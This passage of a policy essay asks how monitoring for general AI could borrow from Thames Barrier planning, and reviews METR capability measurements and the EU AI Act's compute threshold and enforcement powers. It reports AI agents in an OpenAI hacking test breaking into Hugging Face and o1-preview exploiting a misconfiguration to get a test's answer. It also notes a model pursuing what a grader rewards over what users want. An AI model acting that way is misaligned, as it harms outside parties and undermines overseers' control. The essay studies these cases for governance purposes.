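The Barrier's expected date of failure is 2070. The agency plans to reassess all the options by 2030 and choose one by 2040, so deciding takes ten years. Approval, detailed design and construction then take up to 30 years, counted here as the time to build. The agency gives no separate safety margin, but five years is a reasonable assumption because a change that begins just after one review may go unnoticed until the next. The latest start date is therefore 2070 − 10 − 30 − 5 = 2025. Without the margin it is 2030, the agency's deadline for reassessing the options, so the schedule has no slack unless the 30 years include some.

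A faster rise in sea level would bring every date forward. For example, the Barrier might fail once the sea is 18 centimetres higher than in 2020. At 3.6 millimetres a year, that would take 50 years, and the Barrier would fail in 2070. At 4.5 millimetres a year, it would take 40 years, so the Barrier would fail in 2060 and every other date would also come a decade earlier.

| Expected failure | Choose an option by | Start deciding by | Start deciding by, with a 5-year margin |
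|---|---|---|---|
| 2070 | 2040 | 2030 | 2025 |
| 2060 | 2030 | 2020 | 2015 |
| 2050 | 2020 | 2010 | 2005 |

The lower rows may turn out to be realistic. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior agency officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates were closing more often than expected. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion. The agency has said publicly only that it is assessing the options. But if a replacement is needed by 2050 and takes the full 30 years, it should have been chosen by 2020.

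Action can still be worthwhile after the latest start date has passed. If the Barrier will fail in 2060, the agency could start in 2027, decide in three years and still have 30 years to build, though with no margin for delay. It could also try to build faster or make the existing Barrier last longer. Higher upstream walls would reduce the number of closures, as would the agency's plan to stop using the Barrier against smaller river floods by 2035. Both measures would reduce wear but wouldn't make the gates higher.

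An allowance of 40 years is plausible, given how long the first Barrier took. Pressure to build it came after a catastrophic flood in 1953. The authorities chose the site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974, and the Queen opened the Barrier in 1984, 31 years after the flood.

### Noise, late reviews and reluctant governments

The number of closures varies too much from year to year to give a good early warning. The Barrier closed four times in the 1980s and 35 times in the 1990s, according to e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, but by 2020 only three years had seen more than ten closures. One of them, 2013–14, had 50, after record rainfall swelled the river. If the other nine years in a decade had five closures each, the ten-year average would be 9.5. Reacting to that single year would have raised a false alarm, but a planner who waits for the ten-year average to reach 50 may find that engineers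 have already gone years without enough time for repairs.

Neither review found a trend in closures, but the agency still brought the upstream deadline forward by 15 years. It relied on projections and a model, which was sensible because waiting for the closure record to confirm them might have used up the lead time. However, the new date is only as reliable as the model. According to the Financial Times report, closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. If that is an average, the Barrier would reach its limit 15 years before the higher upstream walls are due.

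Average sea level is a steadier indicator, but its measured rate of rise also depends on the period chosen. The rates of 3.6 and 4.5 millimetres a year come from overlapping periods at the same place, and the difference moved the failure date in the example by ten years.

The reviews have also run late. The Environment Agency promised the updated plan for 2022 and published it in April 2023. It planned the next review for 2025 but did not add the summary to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page until 6 August 2026. A year's delay matters little while the sea rises by a few millimetres a year, but a five-year safety margin is too short if reviews can be six years apart.

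Political reluctance may be a bigger problem, because ministers who approve a new barrier in 2030 will have to find money for something that protects London long after they leave office. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan from 2023 to 2100, including a replacement for the Barrier, at about £16.2 billion, roughly 50% more than the 2012 estimate. Officials reportedly put the cost of a new barrier alone even higher. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that it is unclear where the money will come from.

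Ministers can also say that another review would improve the decision, which is usually true. An adaptive plan makes this excuse easier because it allows dates to change. There is no evidence that ministers have ignored a trigger so far, but they have not yet had to make the most expensive decision. The Environment Agency cannot make all the smaller decisions for them either, because it maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences and, outside London, has no express power to make other owners maintain theirs.

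### What does not carry over to general AI

The latest-start-date rule needs an expected date of failure. If a new law takes ten years and estimates of when general AI will arrive run from 2030 to 2060, the latest start date falls between 2020 and 2050. The Thames planners faced a similar spread and used the highest official projection, but that projection came from tested physics, and they could compare it with more than a century of tide measurements. A government that used the earliest published date for general AI would be basing its timetable on the most alarmed forecaster's estimate.

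The sea also rises slowly enough for five-yearly reviews, since it will not rise by half a metre between reviews, whereas AI abilities can appear abruptly. Testing AI more often would help, but if an ability and its danger appear at the same time, no testing schedule leaves ten years to respond.

Human rights law also has no agreed test for failure. The agency can check whether the Barrier still protects against a 1 in 1,000 storm tide or closes more than 50 times a year on average. Some lawyers might say that human rights law fails when nobody can be held responsible for an AI system's decisions, while others would expect judges to adapt the existing rules. Unlike the sea, an AI developer that knows where a trigger lies can change its product to stay below it.

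The lead time is easier to estimate, because a parliament can work out how long a statute or treaty usually takes without predicting anything about AI. If that is longer than any warning its monitors are likely to give, some work has to begin before the warning. Officials could agree on definitions, draft emergency powers and train people to test AI systems, much as the agency wants to secure land before it knows which barrier it will build.

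## Whether the concern about general AI was warranted, 2018 to 2026

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI chose no indicators for general AI, but its 2018 draft recorded why the danger seemed remote. The draft stated that all AI was domain-specific, that AI needed trained scientists and engineers "to precisely specify its targets", and that self-improving general AI still seemed to belong to "the very distant future". The first two statements describe AI at the time, so a new system could make them false. The third is a forecast, which is harder to check because general AI would be absent today whether it were ten years away or a hundred.

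### One system for many subjects

Eleven days before the group published its draft, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described AlphaZero in the journal *Science*. AlphaZero had taught itself chess, shogi and Go well enough to beat the best earlier programs. But the researchers had trained a separate copy for each game, so it was reasonable at the time to call AI domain-specific.

Language models soon changed this, because they learn to predict text and people write about almost everything. In February 2019, two months before the final guidelines, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could translate and summarize text without training for those tasks, though mostly badly. GPT-3 did both much better in 2020. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could write software, discuss a medical case and pass many professional exams. An official who checked the group's statement every year would have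 doubted it in 2020 and would have had to report it as false by 2023.

A single AI system can now attempt tasks in many fields, but it is still much better in some than in others. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Its paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended these measurements from software to other fields, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Progress in those fields followed similar exponential trends, but METR expects the length of task a model can complete to vary by several powers of ten between kinds of work.

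### Who sets the targets

The statement about engineers was already slightly out of date in 2018. A year earlier, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They showed people about 900 pairs of short clips and asked which clip in each pair looked more like a backflip, so nobody had to write a formula for one. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could give an AI system a task in ordinary language.

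However, a request in ordinary language can leave a lot unsaid. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is extremely bad at working out what the user wanted. He adds that it tends to do what an automated grader would reward, which may differ from what the user wanted. His evidence is mostly his own impressions and other users' reactions, so it can't show how common the problem is.

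In 2018, the experts described AI's need for exact targets as a limitation. This need was also a modest protection, because engineers who had to write down a target at least knew what they had written. A system that infers its target can infer the wrong one and pursue it competently.

### Tasks that take people minutes, and then hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, and the AI itself is usually several times faster. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, times them, gives the same tasks to an AI agent (a model with tools that lets it act in several steps), and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

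p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR puts the task-completion time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the exact figure for Mythos is not very informative.

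A model with a 16-hour horizon also can't be relied on to finish two days of work unsupervised. According to the technology writer Ramez Naam, Mythos succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 4 hours. With h = 16 hours, that gives k = 1, and the same curve predicts 99% reliability on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR has not tested whether the curve holds for tasks that short, because doing so would require many more very short tasks.

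The growth rate of AI time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the rise since GPT-4 was easier than it looks, although going from half an hour to 16 hours is still five doublings.

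Even people who follow this measure professionally have underestimated how fast it would rise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting that January, shortly before she joined METR, that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice that of the previous leader. She did not take the estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

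All these tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can check most of the answers. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

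### AI that helps to build AI

Nobody has built the self-improving AGI described in the 2018 draft, but AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, and some publish figures on this.

OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

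People still come up with most of the ideas. According to a Russian account of the same report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI researchers working on safety and the later stages of training said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Researchers working on the first stage of training had developed some solutions with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

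In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these figures to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He calculates that agents succeed at real work 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR uses outside contractors, who may need up to ten times as long as someone who knows the project, but that can't explain all of it.

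Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is weaker evidence than the gap itself, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they hand over as the models improved. If researchers give a better agent harder work, its success rate can stay flat while its ability rises.

### Whether research has sped up

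METR has tried to measure the effect on research as a whole. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace. The estimate varies considerably with the method, and Anthropic's own earlier estimates were less than double.

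| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| METR, using Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic, documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic, documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |

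*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the figures for the different methods. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main figure is higher than the one for Haiku because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Naam cites a different analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Naam also thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's progress gives his view some support. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of a widely used index, while the research institute Epoch AI puts the pace for all leading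 models since late 2024 at 14 points a year.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but the removal leaves the public dependent on METR's judgement, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR in turn depends on Anthropic's cooperation. METR has still been willing to criticise the company, finding in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusions about the risks of automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence (METR, 2026).

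Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, research as a whole might only double in speed. Suppose AI makes 52% of the work 12 times as fast, while the other 48%, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what to try, takes as long as before. Research would then take 0.48 + 0.52/12 of the original time, making it about 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only about 2.1 times as fast. Further acceleration would depend on AI taking over the remaining work, much of which requires the judgement that the models lacked in METR's tests.

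Faster research also doesn't necessarily make progress accelerate. Suppose each improvement to a model takes 20% more research than the one before. If each improvement makes research 10% faster, the next takes 1.2/1.1 = 1.09 times as long, and progress slows down. If each makes research 30% faster, the next takes 1.2/1.3 = 0.92 times as long, and progress accelerates. METR measured a speed-up in research, which is compatible with both cases. It saw no evidence of an obstacle that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible obstacles.

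Nobody has shown that self-improving general AI is imminent. But companies now measure how much their models contribute to developing later models, and OpenAI wants the law to require such measurements. By 2026, an official could no longer plan for general AI to arrive in "the very distant future" without defending that assumption.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. OpenAI paused some of its work afterwards, and its researchers shifted towards safety work.

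Muller and the EU group had both asked for attention to unknown unknowns and black swans. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, defines a black swan as an event with extreme consequences that is surprising relative to somebody's knowledge and beliefs. In "Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment and management" (2015), he distinguished three kinds:

- unknown unknowns, which no scientist has thought of;
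- unknown knowns, which some people know about but the people assessing the risk do not;
- events that the assessors have listed but judged too unlikely to worry about.

By this definition, the same event can be a black swan for one organisation and an expected failure for another. The 2011 tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant is a common example of an event that assessors knew was possible but dismissed.

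The risk of such a breach was already known. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and colleagues, described how a system might get a high score in a way its designers never intended. In September 2024, OpenAI reported a small case. During a hacking test, its o1-preview model found that the target was not running, used a configuration mistake to reach the system that managed the test, and obtained the answer from there. OpenAI said at the time that the behaviour showed elements of seeking power as a means to another goal.

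OpenAI therefore knew that its models might go outside a test, and presumably thought its barriers would hold. For OpenAI, the breach comes closest to an event that assessors listed and dismissed, though outsiders would need the company's earlier risk assessments to be sure. For Hugging Face, the breach may have been an unknown known, if its security staff had prepared for human attackers but not for another company's test. Neither label fits completely, because Aven reserves "black swan" for events with extreme consequences, and the breach was serious but far from a catastrophe.

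The agents did not have to be generally intelligent in any demanding sense, and they were not redesigning themselves. Someone watching only for the self-improving AGI of the 2018 draft would have had nothing to report before July 2026. Avin and Belfield's advice on robustness and security was more relevant, although they worried more about malicious people than about an AI attacking without being told to.

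### The forecasts, and AI as a normal technology

Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now thinks that AI will rapidly improve itself in 2027, according to Mother Jones. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months either a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. People who fear such outcomes usually think they are more likely to be a few years away. The original *AI 2027* forecast correctly anticipated that AI would speed up AI research, but Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of real research tasks more than a hundredfold.

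"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument for slower change. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Engineers first have to turn a new method into useful products, and then companies, hospitals and courts have to change how they work. Safety rules and the consequences of mistakes slow this down, especially where errors can kill. Passing a law exam does not mean a model can do a lawyer's job. Kapoor was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks.

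This is a strong argument about how quickly AI will change the economy. It is weaker for AI research, where the companies that invent the tools are also the first to use them, and no regulator has to approve a new way of writing code. It also gives little reassurance about accidents during testing, since nobody had adopted the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Supporters of the normal-technology view also point to market indicators. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that they prefer these to the opinions of people in the industry, who may overestimate what they are building.

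Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, which was announced less than two weeks before the EU group presented its guidelines. They now disagree about where neural networks will lead. LeCun still maintained in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and lack a good model of the physical world. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data, said the same month that GPT-6 Astra was not general AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and in 2024 he estimated a 10% to 20% chance that it would wipe out humanity within thirty years. Bengio founded an organisation in 2025 to develop AI that explains the world without pursuing goals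 of its own.

LeCun and Marcus could be right about language models but wrong to feel safe, if another method succeeds. Even if nobody builds a superhuman AI for fifty years, Hinton and Bengio could still be right that one would be dangerous.

### Near, catastrophic, or worth watching

The claim that general AI is near has much better support now than it had in 2018. AI now works across many subjects, accepts loosely worded goals, completes far longer tasks and contributes to its own development. This evidence doesn't establish when general AI will arrive, because it comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers, and nobody knows how soon AI will acquire the judgement that research and most professions require.

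The claim that general AI would be catastrophic has gained much less support. Higher test scores suggest that a harmful system could do more damage, but they do not show that a system would be harmful. The breach is better evidence because it showed that capable agents can attack outsiders without being told to. But people discovered and investigated it, and a break-in at one company is far less serious than the loss of human control everywhere. Estimates of that danger, including Hinton's, are still mostly personal judgements.

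Monitoring needs much less support than either claim. Suppose, for example, that there is a 40% chance of general AI by 2050, and that the machine-learning researchers are right to give a 5% chance of an outcome such as human extinction if it comes. The combined probability is 2%, which falls within the range of about 0.9% to 13.3% where monitoring was the lowest-cost choice in the earlier comparison. On that comparison's assumptions about cost and detection, even someone who thinks general AI will probably not arrive before 2050 can therefore justify monitoring. A sceptic would have to put the probability below about 0.9% to reject it on these grounds. Someone who accepts Hinton's figure might want to go straight to restrictions.

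Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions based on speculative dangers, but they recommend that governments reduce uncertainty by funding research and monitoring AI's use, risks and failures. They would probably choose different indicators from Kokotajlo, focusing more on what happens when people use AI at work. A monitor could collect both kinds of indicator and would learn most from the points of disagreement, such as the length of research tasks.

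Such a monitor would also need access to companies' unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. Without access to them, METR would have seen less of the acceleration.

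## The EU's legal threshold for powerful models, and the public bodies that watch them

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has the monitor, indicator and trigger that Muller's proposal lacked. The indicator is the amount of computation a company uses to train a model, the trigger is a fixed threshold for that amount, and the monitor is the European Commission's AI Office. But the threshold applies to "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals already do. Such models can still fall far short of general AI.

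### What happens above the threshold

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. If it takes more than 10^25 (ten million billion billion), the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*. A systemic risk is, roughly, a danger that is specific to the most advanced models and could seriously harm health, safety, security or fundamental rights across the EU.

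A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that companies should know whether a model will cross the threshold before they finish it, because training takes considerable planning.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The argument has to be based on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The company must therefore show that the model is safe, much as under the strong precautionary principle. If it fails, however, it can still sell the model but takes on some duties.

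The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists criteria such as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, the computation used, test results and the number of users. After six months, the company can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission does not appear to have announced any designations so far.

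A company whose model poses a systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice to try to show that they comply. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, but the law's duties still apply to it.

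### Estimating the computation

Outsiders can estimate the computation with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is

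6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25,

which is nearly four times the threshold. If Meta had used the same text to train a model with fewer than about 107 billion parameters, it would have stayed below the threshold.

An official who knows what hardware a company used can check the result another way. Suppose the company has 16,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, for a total of 6.4 × 10^18. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take about 69 days. The model crosses the threshold after about 18 days, but anyone who has planned the run knows beforehand that it will, so the Commission can hear about the model before the model has any abilities to test.

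### How the threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, slightly less than a threefold gain each year. If efficiency tripled every year, an ability that once took 10^25 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^23 (10^25 / 3^3) three years later. A company could then build a model with that ability using about 4% of the computation that triggers the duties.

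Meanwhile, the leading companies spend more on training each year. The research institute Epoch AI found that their largest training runs grew roughly fourfold a year up to 2024. If that growth continues, the gap between the two figures will widen quickly.

| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Operations in the largest training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
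| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

The Commission would therefore have to lower the threshold to keep covering models with the same abilities, but raise it to keep covering only the most advanced models. The second aim is closer to the wording of the law, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the models covered may change as the technology advances and society adapts to it.

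Which purpose matters more depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous when cheaper models can do the same, unless governments have found a defence. An AI that could outwit everyone trying to control it would more likely come from the largest training runs, at least at first, so an official concerned with that danger would learn more by watching those runs than by watching every model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

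Lowering the threshold would also extend the systemic-risk duties to many models that nobody considers especially powerful. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all. After three years of threefold annual gains, a threshold lowered to match the original level of ability would be less than four times that figure.

The rate of improvement is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the computation needed to halve. After three years, matching the original ability would take between about 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 operations. Their study measured how well models predict text, and the computation needed for dangerous abilities may fall at a different rate. An automatic yearly cut to the threshold would therefore need regular checks against tests of real models.

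### Why regulators use computation, and what it misses

Computation is a useful measure mainly because officials can calculate it before a training run starts, whereas they can test a model's ability to break into computers only once the model is finished. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that computation is also easy to quantify, tends to rise with a model's abilities, and costs so much that a threshold spares small developers. In the example with 16,000 chips, reaching 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly €14 million if a chip costs €2 an hour. Heim and Koessler recommend using computation as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer examination.

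In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, supports her argument. It uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its estimated training computation is 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. That is a third of the EU threshold, yet the model performed about as well as several leading models of the time. The Commission could still designate such a model, but someone would first have to identify it.

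A count of training operations also does not measure much of what happens after training. Developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or more time to work on a problem, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, hundreds of agents worked together, and an official could not have learned anything about that from the number of operations in training.

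Companies also supply the figures themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. The hardware estimate would be a first step, since data centres and large chip purchases are hard to hide.

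The biggest problem with using the threshold to watch for general AI is that many models have already crossed it. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, so one more notification doesn't show that general AI is any nearer. The threshold is more useful for identifying which developers to question, because those who cross it have to test their models and report serious incidents.

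### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act also allows warnings that do not depend on computation. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or qualifies as one with systemic risk. The panel must name a contact at the company that provides the model and give the facts and reasons behind its suspicion.

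*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel, at least 31 of its 60 members, to support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it receives the answer. If it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert.

The alert is a trigger because a named body must make a decision by a deadline. But the regulation does not require the AI Office to act on an alert or to publish its reasons for closing one. The majority rule protects companies from alerts backed by only a few alarmed scientists, much as the asteroid network protected governments by waiting until three centres agreed. It also prevents 30 experts who believe a model is dangerous from sending an alert.

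The scientists may also struggle to get evidence. A panel member can ask the AI Office to demand information from a company, but only while working on an assigned task and with the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office can refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary or disproportionate.

The panel also started late. The duties on powerful models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reports that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during that year. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten months.

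The panel's members held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, a page last updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no alert. The panel could still have issued one, because the regulation does not expressly list alerts among the documents that the panel's secretariat must publish.

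### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, examine their models and order them to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal talks with companies as the "first tool of choice", with these powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough.

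The Commission sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

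In the autumn, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that they had gone out the previous Friday, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That would be 6 November, almost four months after the Hugging Face breach. She wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

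Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. According to the article, the Commission had sent them questions in October. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

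Any proceedings may depend on an exemption in the Act for research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, because the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. This matters for general AI because a system might escape human control before its developer tried to sell it, and a regulator whose powers began only at the point of sale could not act in time to prevent that.

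### Changing the threshold and the lists

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Act requires the Commission to do this when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because training has become more efficient. It sets no date for a decision and does not specify how much efficiency has to improve. The Thames planners, by contrast, check their indicators every five years. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026.

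Separate rules govern the list of "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, which carry extra duties. The Commission must consider every year whether to amend this list and the list of banned practices. It can add a high-risk use by delegated act only if the use falls within one of eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed, while banning another practice requires a full law.

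The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) was the first yearly review. Most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to ban more practices, and many saw no need to change the high-risk list. They thought it was too early for changes because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and nobody was enforcing the bans. One government suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought existing laws seemed to cover the danger, but flagged the idea for further monitoring.

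The Commission wants evidence of "a demonstrable and comparable risk" before it adds a use to the high-risk list, and does not consider new technology or public concern enough. A speculative risk cannot meet that standard. General AI would also fit the list poorly, because the list consists of particular uses and general AI would have no particular use. Muller's question zero fitted general AI poorly for the same reason.

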